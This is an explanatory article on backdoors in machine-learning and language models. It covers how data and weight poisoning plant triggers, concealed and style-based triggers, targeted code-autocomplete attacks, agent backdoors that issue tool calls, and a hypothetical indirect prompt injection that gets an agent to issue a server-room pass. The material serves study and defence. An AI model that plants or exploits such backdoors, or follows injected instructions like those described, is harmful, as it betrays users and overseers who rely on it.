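# Backdoors in language models and forged identity in access control

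## What a backdoor is and how access decisions work

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule that the model learned in training. When the input contains a particular feature, the model gives an output that an attacker chose in advance; otherwise it behaves normally. For example, an office building might use face recognition to control its front door. A camera photographs whoever is outside, a model matches the photograph to a member of staff, and the door unlocks if that person is allowed in. If the model has a backdoor, it might identify a stranger wearing one particular pair of reading glasses as the chief executive, and the door would open. Without the glasses, or with a different pair, he couldn't get in, and the door would work normally for staff. This example is hypothetical, but in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu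 and colleagues (2017) planted this kind of rule in working face recognition models.

Language models, which power autocomplete, chatbots and software agents, can contain the same kind of rule, triggered by a phrase instead of the glasses. Whether the rule lets anybody in depends on what the surrounding system does with the model's output, so the subject covers both how models learn and how access controls on doors and computers determine who gets in.

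### What models compute and what training changes

A language model takes a text and gives a probability to every token that could come next, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, and it can produce a whole page by repeating these steps. A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a film review, one label from a fixed list. The model at the office door is a classifier whose labels are the names of the staff, plus "unknown".

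Both kinds of model consist of very long lists of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a program runs the model on an example, compares the output with the desired one (for a language model, the token that came next in the text) and adjusts the weights to make the desired output more probable. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes pre-training, in which a model learns the general patterns of language from a huge body of text, from fine-tuning, which trains it further on a smaller dataset for a specific task. Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, so a company that downloads and fine-tunes a pre-trained model starts with whatever rules those weights hold, good or bad.

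This procedure does not distinguish the patterns the model's makers care about from other patterns in the training data. If every training photograph with a certain pair of glasses is labeled with the executive's name, learning to identify her by the glasses reduces the training error, just as learning her facial features does.

### Backdoor, trigger, payload and poisoning

Write *f* for the attacked model, *x* for an ordinary input and *x\** for the same input with the attacker's feature added. The model has a backdoor if two things hold:

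- on clean inputs, *f(x)* is what an honest model would give;
- on inputs with the feature, *f(x\*)* is the attacker's target, whatever *x* was.

In practice, both conditions are statistical. Chen and colleagues require a high probability of the target output, for instance above 90%, and performance on clean test data that stays high. A pair of glasses that fails to trigger the backdoor one time in twenty still meets the first condition, and an intruder may be able to try again.

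The trigger is the feature that activates the rule, and it can be a word, a phrase, an object or a voice. The payload is the resulting output or action. Terms vary, and Chen and colleagues call the trigger a "backdoor key", while other authors call a backdoored model a Trojan. A classifier's payload can only be one of its labels, here the executive's name, but a language model's payload can vary much more. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned small language models to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. When a short phrase precedes the question, the backdoored model instead agrees with the user, for example that the capital of Peru is Quito. An agent is a language model that can act through tools, so its payload can be an action such as sending an email or running a command.

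Attackers plant backdoors by poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two forms of poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or modifies training examples. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the model and can alter its weights directly. At the office door, an employee who helps collect the training photographs could poison the data, and a supplier who delivers the finished model could alter its weights.

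Many poisoning attacks don't create a backdoor. The earliest ones that Vassilev and colleagues list, against a computer worm detector in 2006 and a spam filter in 2008, made the whole product worse. Other attacks target a few chosen inputs and need no trigger. Attacks that degrade the whole product are easier to detect because its error rate jumps. Backdoors appeal to attackers largely because they don't raise the error rate.

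### Measuring a backdoor

Three numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the payload. Clean accuracy is how often the model is right on inputs without the trigger. The rate of accidental activation is the share of inputs without the trigger that still produce the payload.

Suppose someone tests the door model on 600 photographs:

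| Photographs | Number | Result | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff without the trigger glasses | 400 | 388 labelled correctly | Clean accuracy 97% |
| People other than the executive, in the trigger glasses | 100 | 94 labelled as the executive | Attack success rate 94% |
| People other than the executive, in similar glasses | 100 | 3 labelled as the executive | Accidental activation 3% |

The second and third rows leave out the executive herself, because labelling her as the executive is correct and counting it would inflate both rates. Suppose also that a model trained on honest photographs gets 390 of the first 400 right. The poisoned model then gets only two fewer right, a gap that nobody would investigate, and an acceptance test that used only the first row would pass it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025)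 makes the same point about language models, noting that usual evaluations can miss a behaviour that appears only under very specific conditions.

The attack success rate needs a baseline, because a clean model also makes mistakes. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, tested a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The trigger was a long, harmless-looking sentence about a cinema visit. The backdoored model gave the attacker's label to 95.97% of the reviews containing the trigger, while a clean model gave that label to 6.21% of them, so the backdoor accounts for roughly 90 percentage points of the attack success rate.

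More awkwardly for attackers, they also found that ordinary text could activate the backdoor by accident, because parts of the trigger sentence worked nearly as well as the whole. Two shortened versions that an ordinary reviewer might write produced the attacker's label in 94.41% and 92.65% of cases, and a third did so in 39.59%. Clean accuracy did not reveal the problem, since it was 93.41%, against 93.46% for the clean model. Users will eventually notice a backdoor that fires so easily. Even the 3% in the door example could expose the attacker. If 200 people in similar glasses arrive each day, the entry log will show about six visits a day by an executive who was somewhere else.

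Papers define this third measure differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Yang and colleagues average it over fragments of the trigger that people might really use. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) counts inputs with part of the trigger or none of it. In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023), where the payload is toxic text, the "accidental trigger rate" is the average toxicity score of the model's outputs on harmless prompts. Souly and colleagues report the reverse, "near-trigger accuracy", which is the share of look-alike triggers that leave the model's behaviour unchanged. In the office door example, it would be 97%. A test with close look-alikes is much harsher than one with random inputs, so a low rate means little unless the reader knows which inputs the testers used.

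### Authentication, authorization and credentials

Access control is the process of admitting or refusing people and programs. The system first decides who is making the request, which is called authentication. It then looks up what that person or program may do, which is called authorization.

The glasses corrupt only the first step, identification. The list of permissions is correct, and the lock opens because the model has identified the wearer as the chief executive, who may enter. An attacker would therefore pick a target with wide privileges. Chen and colleagues describe a building where face recognition has replaced badges and the attacker takes the identity of an employee who can enter most rooms. If the model had labelled him as a trainee who may enter only the lobby, the same backdoor would have let him into only the lobby. A forged identity trigger is a trigger that makes a compromised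 system treat its bearer as someone with access.

Authentication is supposed to rest on more than a person's word. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set out requirements for people who use US government systems over networks, and the accompanying *Glossary* defines a claimed identity as a declaration that nobody has yet validated or verified. To authenticate, the claimant, the person whose identity is in question, proves possession and control of something the system has already tied to an account, such as a password or a cryptographic device. Authorization is the decision to grant access, typically made by automatically checking the person's attributes.

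NIST reserves "credential" for the record that binds an identity to such a device or password. In everyday use, a credential is any evidence of identity that can be checked without relying on the claimant's word, such as a key, a token or an enrolled face. Someone who types "I am the finance director" into a chat window is only making a claim, but a message with the finance director's digital signature comes with a credential, because the recipient can check the signature against a key on file.

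The reading glasses fit neither description, because the stranger claimed nothing and the company never issued or enrolled the glasses. Yet the compromised model treats them like a credential. Only the attacker knows about this credential, and no administrator can revoke it because it appears on no list.

### How a model backdoor differs from other attacks

Several other attacks also end with a system doing what an outsider wants. Three questions separate them.

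| Attack | Who must act before deployment? | What must appear in the input? | Does the attack alter the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model backdoor | Someone with access to the training data, the training code or the weights | The trigger | Yes |
| Software backdoor | Someone who can change the program | Often a secret password or command | No, it alters ordinary code |
| Adversarial example | Nobody | An input that the attacker has modified to cause an error | No |
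| Prompt injection | Nobody | Instructions from an untrusted source | No |
| Jailbreak | Nobody | A request built to get past the model's restrictions | No |

The idea of a model backdoor comes from software backdoors. A classic software backdoor is a line of code in a login program that accepts a password chosen by the attacker. Such code can be hard to spot. In 2003, someone tried to secretly add two lines to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, that looked like a check of a caller's privileges but actually granted them. Reviewers can still identify the lines responsible by reading the code. They can't do this with a backdoored model, because the backdoor is stored in the model's weights, many of which are also used for its normal tasks.

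An adversarial example exploits errors that the model already makes. The attacker modifies an input, often too slightly for a person to notice, until the model gets it wrong. A backdoor attacker instead puts a trigger into the training data and later into the input. Vassilev and colleagues find that, among attacks on systems that classify or predict, only backdoors require control over both training and test data, though they add that an attacker who controls the training code can also plant one.

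Prompt injection and jailbreaks are attacks on language models, and people often confuse them. A language model receives its developer's instructions and everyone else's text in one stream. In a prompt injection, the attacker exploits this by supplying text that the model treats as an instruction. The injection is indirect if the text is in a web page, email or document that the model reads on someone else's behalf. A jailbreak is an attempt to get output that the developer has forbidden. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that the jailbreaker is typically the user, whereas in an indirect injection the attacker plants instructions in outside material. However, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) allows that a jailbreak can be a type of prompt injection, or the purpose of one. Neither changes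 the model's weights. *Patcher* (2026) uses this to distinguish jailbreaks from backdoors, which are stored in the weights and persist across conversations.

Some attacks combine features of two categories in the table. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes one that hides an instruction in the chat template, the code that formats a conversation before the model receives it. Somebody has to tamper with the template in advance, as with a backdoor, but the weights are unchanged and the model only follows an instruction, as with prompt injection. The paper calls this a backdoor, which fairly describes what the victim experiences. For anyone looking for the fault, it is closer to a software backdoor, and inspecting the weights would reveal nothing.

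### Two cases

A property company lets an agent read incoming email and issue visitor passes. A stranger emails the agent and attaches a delivery note that includes an instruction, in white text on a white background, to issue him a pass to the server room. The agent issues the pass. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. The instruction is in the text the agent reads, so the attacker doesn't need to modify the model.

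Suppose instead that the note contains only an odd order number, and the agent issues a server room pass to anyone who quotes it. Because the number is not an instruction, the link between it and the pass probably existed before the email arrived. That link could be in the weights, the template or the program around them. To test the weights, the company can load a trusted copy and send the email again. If the agent stops issuing passes, the original weights are probably the cause. Otherwise, the company can check the template and the program next.

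In the second case, the office door admits a woman in brightly patterned glasses as the head of finance, and the security team suspects a backdoor. On her laptop, investigators find a copy of the door's face model, which its maker publishes for download, and a program that altered the pattern thousands of times until the model identified her as the head of finance. The pattern is an adversarial example, not a backdoor, because she searched the finished model for a weakness instead of planting one.

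Without the laptop, the team would have found it harder to tell whether the frames carried a backdoor trigger or a pattern computed for one face. They could lend the frames to a colleague, since a backdoor trigger ought to work on most faces, while a pattern computed for one face may fail on another. But attackers can also search for patterns that work across many inputs, so success with a colleague would be weak evidence of a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can tell a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. If the model's behaviour doesn't settle the question, the team needs to know who supplied the photographs, who trained the model and who has handled the file since. The answer affects the repair, because retraining on photographs that the company has vetted should remove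 a planted rule, but the woman with the laptop could run her search again on the new model.

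## Backdoors in text classifiers and text prediction

The simplest way to plant a backdoor in a text model is to add training examples that contain the trigger and are labelled with the attacker's chosen output. The victim then trains the model as usual. In early experiments, researchers planted backdoors in models that suggested the next word, classified film reviews or completed lines of code. Those models are far smaller than today's chatbots, but training attaches a behaviour to a trigger in much the same way in both.

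### How training on mixed data creates the rule

Suppose a classifier learns from 10,000 film reviews, half of them positive and half negative. An attacker copies 100 of the negative reviews, inserts the same unrelated sentence into each copy, labels the copies positive and adds them to the training data. A model that ignores the sentence gets those 100 copies wrong. A model that calls every review positive gets them right but gets the 5,000 original negative reviews wrong. The model does best if it calls a review positive when the sentence is present and otherwise judges it by its other words. Training therefore tends to produce that rule.

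Training changes the weights in small steps. A poisoned review is labeled positive but full of words like "boring", so the model at first confidently predicts a negative label, and the correction is large. Part of the correction makes "boring" count as a more positive word. Training on the honest reviews, where "boring" usually goes with a negative label, soon undoes that part. The rest of the correction links the inserted sentence to the positive label, and nothing undoes this link because no honest review contains the sentence. *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) explains that this is why an attacker wants poisoned examples to differ clearly from ordinary ones in the feature used as the trigger.

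Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, express the attacker's goal as one quantity to minimize. With *f*, *x* and *x\** as before, let *y* be the correct output for *x* and *t* the attacker's target. The loss *ℓ* measures how far an output is from the desired one. In slightly different notation from theirs, training looks for the weights that minimize

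(1 − *λ*) × [average of *ℓ*(*f*(*x*), *y*) over clean examples] + *λ* × [average of *ℓ*(*f*(*x\**), *t*) over poisoned examples]

The first term is the ordinary training objective. It keeps clean accuracy high and confines the backdoor to the trigger, because giving the payload on clean inputs increases this term. The second term is large when the trigger is present but the payload doesn't appear. The number *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. At 0 the model is trained normally, and at 1 it is trained only on poisoned examples and may give the payload on every input.

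An attacker who trains the model can choose *λ* freely. If the attacker can only add data, *λ* is the poisoned share of the training set, because the victim's software averages the loss over all the examples, as Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*. That share is about 1% for the film reviews.

The same objective works for a model that writes text. The loss then depends on the probability the model assigns to each token of the desired response. If the payload is a fixed sentence, it appears in training far more often than any honest response. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works through a case with 10,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, and three passes through the data. The payload appears 3,000 times and each honest example three times, so the model memorizes the payload strongly.

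In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) explain exactly, for a model with a single artificial neuron, why a small share of poisoned training data is enough and why accuracy on clean inputs barely suffers. They calculate how strong the trigger must be for a given poisoned share *π*, where strength means how far the trigger shifts the input, like the darkness of a mark on a photograph. If the model can only weigh features it already has, the required strength is proportional to *π*^(−1/2), so cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 100 requires a trigger ten times as strong. If training can also shape new features, it produces a detector for the trigger, and the required strength is proportional to *π*^(−1/4), so the same cut requires a trigger only about three times as strong.

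In both cases, a small amount of poison makes the model slightly better on one class and slightly worse on the other, and the two effects cancel out. The remaining change in clean accuracy depends on the square of the poisoned share, which is only 0.0001 when the share is 1%. A single neuron is much simpler than a real network, but Seddik and Seddik also trained larger networks on standard image sets. Networks that could learn features needed a weaker trigger at every poisoned share they tried. Seddik and Seddik suggest that this may help explain Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a large language model hardly grows with the size of its training set.

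According to *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), if the attacker strengthens the trigger only in the training data, the attack success rate rises to a peak and then falls. One possible reason is that poisoned examples with a very strong trigger are so easy to classify that they have less influence on the model's weights.

The learned rule can also be broader than the attacker intended. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes it as a shortcut in which the model maps inputs with the trigger to one region of its internal representation and gives everything in that region the target label, regardless of the input's meaning. Other inputs can be mapped to that region too. This fits the earlier finding by Yang and colleagues that shortened versions of a trigger sentence worked nearly as well as the full sentence.

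### A sentence in a film review

The first backdoors of this kind were in image classifiers. In 2017 Gu and colleagues trained a road sign classifier that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it had a particular mark on it. The following year Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model that suggests the next word. When a user typed the start of a certain sentence, the model suggested ending it with a word the attacker had chosen. In 2019 Dai and Chen applied the idea to text classification in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*.

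Dai and Chen targeted an LSTM, a type of network that reads a text word by word and keeps a running memory of what it has read. The network learned to sort film reviews from 10,000 examples. The attacker knew nothing about the network or the training program and could only tamper with its training data. He inserted a bland remark about having watched a 3D film into some negative reviews and relabelled them as positive. He put the remark at random places, even in the middle of another sentence, so that the model would respond to it anywhere and he could later put it where it read naturally.

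Dai and Chen tried three versions of the remark, with 5, 10 and 15 words, and tested each on 300 negative reviews. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over five runs.

| Poisoned reviews | 5-word trigger | 10-word trigger | 15-word trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.5%) | 57.52% | 72.59% | 78.44% |
| 100 (1%) | 81.96% | 90.29% | 95.47% |
| 200 (2%) | 96.76% | 98.15% | 98.32% |
| 500 (5%) | 98.60% | 99.73% | 99.40% |

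A longer trigger sentence helped the attack a lot when little of the training data was poisoned, but length hardly mattered once the share reached 2%. This agrees with *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021), which lists the share of poisoned data, the size of the trigger and the complexity of the model among the factors that decide whether poisoning succeeds.

Accuracy on clean reviews was 84.50% for the model trained without poisoned data and between 83.49% and 84.43% for the models trained with it. The clean model misclassified about one review in six, but Dai and Chen don't report how many of the negative test reviews it would have classified as positive. If its errors were evenly spread, that figure would be around 15%. The 57.52% in the first row would then partly reflect ordinary errors, though this baseline makes little difference to the results above 95%.

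### Rare words in a downloaded model

Dai and Chen's attacker needed access to the victim's training data. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, considered a victim who has clean data but starts from someone else's model. They poisoned the weights of BERT, a pre-trained language model that many companies were then downloading and adapting, and fine-tuned it on clean data as a victim would.

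The triggers were rare, meaningless letter pairs such as "cf" and "mn". A common word like "the" would set off the backdoor in unrelated texts and expose it. Fine-tuning would probably also overwrite the backdoor, because the word would often appear with correct labels. A rare word rarely appears in the fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning barely changes the weights the attacker set for it.

Even so, fine-tuning sometimes weakened the backdoor. When the attacker had the victim's dataset, ordinary poisoned training flipped 100% of negative sentences to positive, compared with 4.2% for a clean model. When the attacker had only film reviews from another source, the rate fell to 14.5%, and clean accuracy dropped from 92.9% to 83.1%, which a victim would notice. Kurita and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that penalized weight changes from poisoned training when they opposed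 those from fine-tuning. With this term, the backdoor flipped 99.8% of negative sentences and clean accuracy was 92.7%. The term wasn't always necessary, since plain poisoning with restaurant or product reviews also reached 100%, but it made the attack much less dependent on which dataset the attacker had.

For the company that downloads a model, the consequence is awkward. Checking its own fine-tuning data, however carefully, would not have revealed this backdoor.

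### Poison that doesn't mention the trigger

An engineer who notices that a model behaves oddly around one phrase can search the training data for that phrase. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, tested whether an attacker could evade this search by leaving the phrase out of the poisoned training examples. They also wanted the trigger to be a phrase that ordinary people write, so that the attacker wouldn't have to alter the model's input.

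Researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, on 67,439 examples from film reviews plus 50 poison examples. The trigger was the film title "James Bond: No Time to Die". They then took 100 negative sentences and replaced the main noun phrase in each with the title. The model labelled all 100 sentences positive when the poison examples contained the title, and 49 when they did not. Accuracy on clean examples fell by at most 0.1 percentage points in any experiment, from 94.8% to 94.7%.

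To make the concealed poison, a search program started with sentences that contained the title and replaced their tokens one at a time. At each step it estimated how training on the altered sentence would change the model's answers about the film, and continued until no token of the title remained. The resulting sentences were often broken English, but a search for "James Bond" would not find them.

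The account of training above does not fully explain this result, because the trigger never appears next to the false label. The model uses many of the same weights for different texts, so training on one text can change its output for another. Wallace and colleagues tested one explanation, that the model represents the concealed examples and the James Bond sentences in nearly the same way. This was at best a partial explanation, because in the model before poisoning, many concealed examples were farther from the James Bond sentences than ordinary training examples were.

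The figure of 67,439 also makes the poison seem scarcer than it was, because most of those examples are fragments of other sentences in the set. Only about 6,900 are whole sentences, and 50 poison examples equal roughly 0.7% of that number, close to the shares that Dai and Chen used. The attack is still remarkable for how little it affects the rest of the model.

Text generation proved harder to control than classification, because the attacker has to slant a whole passage rather than change one label, and has less control over each word. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on about 50,000 Reddit comments, prompted it with "Apple iPhone", and had people judge 100 of its continuations. With 150 concealed poison examples, nearly 20% of the continuations were negative. Even poison that named the iPhone had no effect with fewer than 50 examples.

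In a third experiment, poisoned training examples made a German-to-English translation model translate the German for "iced coffee" as "hot coffee". With more than 30 poisoned sentence pairs that openly contained both phrases, the model made the error every time. With up to 150 partly concealed examples, which could still contain the word "coffee", it made the error in just over 40% of cases.

These triggers harm a different kind of victim, such as a company that uses a poisoned classifier to find out what people on social media think of the iPhone. Every post about the phone already contains the trigger, so the company gets a false picture of public opinion from honest posts, without anyone inserting a strange word.

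### Code suggestions for one company

Code autocomplete works like text prediction on a phone. The editor sends the lines above the cursor to a language model, which ranks possible continuations. Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) showed in *You Autocomplete Me* that an attacker could make such a model recommend insecure code, and could limit the attack to one chosen project.

One payload concerned encryption. A programmer who uses a standard encryption library often has to choose a mode, which determines how the software handles a message longer than one block. ECB mode encrypts each block separately with the same key, so identical blocks of the message produce identical blocks of ciphertext, and an eavesdropper can see where the message repeats. CBC, a common alternative, avoids this. The clean autocompleter almost always suggested CBC first, and the attacker wanted it to suggest ECB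 first.

To aim the attack at one project, Schuster and colleagues looked for text that appeared in most of its files and almost nowhere else. This could be a copyright line with a company's name, a comment with a developer's name and email address, or a line loading a module that only that project used. One project was identifiable by its formatting, a standard first line followed by blank lines and an empty comment, which appeared in only about 0.1% of other files. The identifying text had to be near the top of the file because the autocompleter reads only what comes before the cursor.

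The attacker then prepared two sets of training files, one with files that contained one of the signs and used ECB, and the other with files that lacked the sign and used CBC. Because the attacker built both sets from the same original files, the sign was the main consistent difference between them, and the model learned to base its suggested mode on it. The backdoor's trigger therefore required both that the programmer be choosing an encryption mode and that the file contain the target's sign.

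Schuster and colleagues tested this on files from ten projects, using an autocompleter based on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. When the attacker fine-tuned the autocompleter directly, its rate of suggesting ECB first rose from 0% to 73.6% in the targeted files and reached only 0.3% in other files. The secure examples also lowered the model's average confidence in ECB in those other files, from 7.7% to 0.3%. This made the autocompleter safer for everyone else, and a security team that tested it on its own untargeted projects would have seen an improvement.

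The weaker attacker, who could only add files to the public code used for training, had less precise control. ECB became the top suggestion in 49.5% of targeted files, but also in 22.0% of others. The same data poisoning never made ECB the top suggestion in Pythia, an autocompleter of a different design. However, a similar attack that recommended an outdated connection protocol succeeded in 96.7% of targeted files and 11.7% of others.

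The model's overall quality showed little sign of the attacks. Under the direct attack with ECB, the correct completion was among GPT-2's top five suggestions in 91.1% of cases, down from 92.7%. Data poisoning caused no drop. These numbers describe only suggestions, however, and a programmer still has to accept one before it does any harm.

The autocompleter uses a copyright line to identify who is writing, but it cannot verify that the line is genuine. A stranger who copied the line into an unrelated project would probably get the insecure suggestions too. This hardly matters for the attack, because the line selects a victim and nobody gains anything by forging it. In an access control system, the same weakness would let an intruder gain someone else's privileges by copying whatever identifies that person.

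### The forms a text trigger can take

The experiments described so far used rare words, whole sentences, ordinary names and signs of a file's origin as triggers. Words and sentences are easy to insert, but they often look out of place. Qi and colleagues used a grammatical pattern as the trigger instead of any particular word or sentence. Their software rewrote sentences so that each began with a subordinate clause. For example, "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". The rewritten sentences were usually fluent.

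The attack success rate exceeded 90% in all of Qi and colleagues' tests and came close to 100% in some. But they poisoned 20% or 30% of the training data, far more than Dai and Chen. They chose these shares to maximize the success rate while losing less than two points of accuracy, so smaller shares might also have worked. Another drawback for the attacker is that many people begin sentences with "when" or "if", so a spam filter with this backdoor would probably let through some spam from people who didn't know about the backdoor.

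Style is an even looser pattern. In *Mind the Style of Text!* (2021), Qi and five co-authors rewrote texts in a chosen style and used that style as the trigger. Wei and colleagues extended this to current large language models with six styles: biblical, poetic, Shakespearean, informal, legal and step-by-step. An attacker can change a message's style without changing its meaning. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) uses the emotional tone of the text as the trigger.

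Terms for these forms vary between papers. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey, calls characters and sentences explicit triggers, and style and syntax implicit ones. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, call a trigger "syntactic" if it consists of specific tokens and "semantic" if it depends on meaning, such as any question about a certain politician. By their definition a rare word is a syntactic trigger, but it is not syntactic in the sense that Qi and colleagues use. Das and colleagues also describe composite triggers, which spread several words over different parts of a prompt and work only when all are present.

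| Form of trigger | Example | Usual supplier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | A meaningless letter pair | Attacker | Kurita and colleagues |
| Fixed sentence | A remark about watching a film | Attacker | Dai and Chen |
| Syntax | A subordinate clause at the start | Attacker | Qi and colleagues |
| Style | Biblical or legal wording | Attacker | Wei and colleagues |
| Ordinary name or phrase | A film title or a product | Unwitting user | Wallace and colleagues |
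| Sign of origin | A copyright line in a code file | Unwitting user | Schuster and colleagues |

Triggers that look different can have similar effects inside a model. Iwahana and colleagues planted word, style and syntax triggers in current language models, each of which made the model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. They measured how each trigger changed the model's internal activity, layer by layer, and compared the directions of those changes on a scale where 1 means identical. From the middle layers onward, two triggers of the same form scored 0.8 to 1.0, and triggers of different forms often scored 0.6 to 0.8. Some of the similarity may be because all the triggers led to similar answers.

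*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines triggers that make a model switch to another language. The model detects the trigger in its early layers, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through. The trigger then appears to activate components that the model already uses for the output language. Training may therefore only have to add a small link to an existing ability, which could be another reason why so little poisoned data is needed.

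### Who supplies the trigger

Wang and colleagues divide backdoors in language models by who puts the trigger into the input. In one group, the attacker may type the trigger or send it in an email or support ticket that the model will process. In the other, an ordinary user unknowingly supplies it, for instance by asking about a politician whose name makes the model produce propaganda. In a system that takes speech, the trigger can be somebody's voice.

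The two groups need opposite kinds of trigger. Kurita and colleagues avoided common words because other people would set off the backdoor by accident. Wallace and colleagues chose phrases that other people would write, because their attack depended on other people triggering it. The rate of accidental activation is therefore a sensible measure of quality for the first group, but it has to be interpreted carefully for the second. If a user asks about the iPhone and gets a hostile answer, the backdoor has worked as planned, so the meaningful test is whether it also fires on questions about other phones.

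Triggers that users supply reach more people, but their effects can be harder to control. In more than 1,000 evaluations, Das and colleagues found that topic-based triggers were generally better than specific tokens at making a model's output about the topic negative. Neither kind was good at making the output positive.

The form of a trigger doesn't determine who will supply it. A remark about a film may be a trigger that only the attacker is meant to use, but a real reviewer might write the same remark. The copyright line that Schuster and colleagues use as a trigger normally comes from the victim, but anyone can paste it into a file.

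A forged identity trigger has to come from the intruder or someone helping him. If the trigger were a common greeting, the system would soon give dozens of people administrator rights, and somebody would investigate. The intruder needs a trigger that he can produce whenever he wants but that hardly anyone else will produce by chance. A rare word or an unusual sentence meets both conditions, but a popular film title doesn't, because other people are likely to type it too.

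## Backdoors in current large language models and agents

A film review classifier learns from one dataset and outputs a label. A current large language model goes through several rounds of training on data from many suppliers, and when it runs as an agent, its output can delete files or send email. An attacker therefore has more places to plant a backdoor and more to gain from one. But the developer often keeps training the model afterward, which might erase the backdoor.

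The first round is pre-training, mostly on text from the web. The later rounds are post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations. In preference training, it learns from pairs of responses, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

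### When the payload is an action

An agent consists of a model and a program called a harness, which connects the model to tools. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model replies with either a message or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs, such as a command to run. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model receives next. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

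A backdoor can make a model write a tool call the attacker has chosen. As Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Kerkoporta*, the harness executes any correctly formatted call, harmful or not. A poisoned autocompleter's suggestion had no effect until a programmer accepted it, but an agent can act without anyone's approval unless the harness requires it. The agent's privileges limit the damage, but they are often the same as the user's.

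An attacker can poison a model first and decide later what the payload will do. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The model only had to memorize that command, and the attacker could rewrite the script at any time without changing the model.

### How an attacker reaches the model

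Scraped web text is the most accessible way to plant a backdoor, because anyone can publish a web page and pre-training datasets are too large to read. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, enough to poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pre-training dataset. Such an attacker cannot control what else the model learns or how the developer later formats its instructions.

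Fine-tuning data comes from fewer people than pretraining data. Developers often get it from outside contractors, and an attacker could work for one, although Souly and colleagues note that how feasible this is has been less well studied. Developers also record one agent's work on live websites and train another agent on the recordings, so someone who controls one of those websites may be able to influence the training data.

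An attacker can also supply the model itself. Anyone can upload a fine-tuned model to a public hub and advertise it as better at coding. According to Syros and colleagues, there is no established way to certify that a downloaded model is free of backdoors. Some uploads are only adapters, small files of extra weights that modify a base model, but even an adapter can hold a backdoor. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) found that the attack succeeded 100% of the time when they trained only an adapter, compared with 96.88% when they trained all the weights.

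Companies that train their own models are also exposed if someone breaks into the system where they store the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor that can be added without training data by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units that make up the model. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that the researchers picked neurons that rarely activate in normal use and edited them to detect a trigger and make the model output a command. In one example, a change of date could set off the backdoor during a routine task. Microsoft has not seen attackers use this technique.

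A downloaded model usually comes with a chat template, and *BadTemplate* describes how an attacker can tamper with it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists prompt templates as part of an agent's supply chain, along with model files, training datasets and software packages.

### Why a fixed count matters more than a percentage

Earlier studies of pre-training usually assumed that the attacker controlled some percentage of the data. Souly and colleagues tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger models trained on more text. A backdoored model would write normally until it received the trigger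 and then produce gibberish.

An attack counted as successful if it raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity measures how hard text is to predict, so nonsense scores high. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models did not protect the largest ones.

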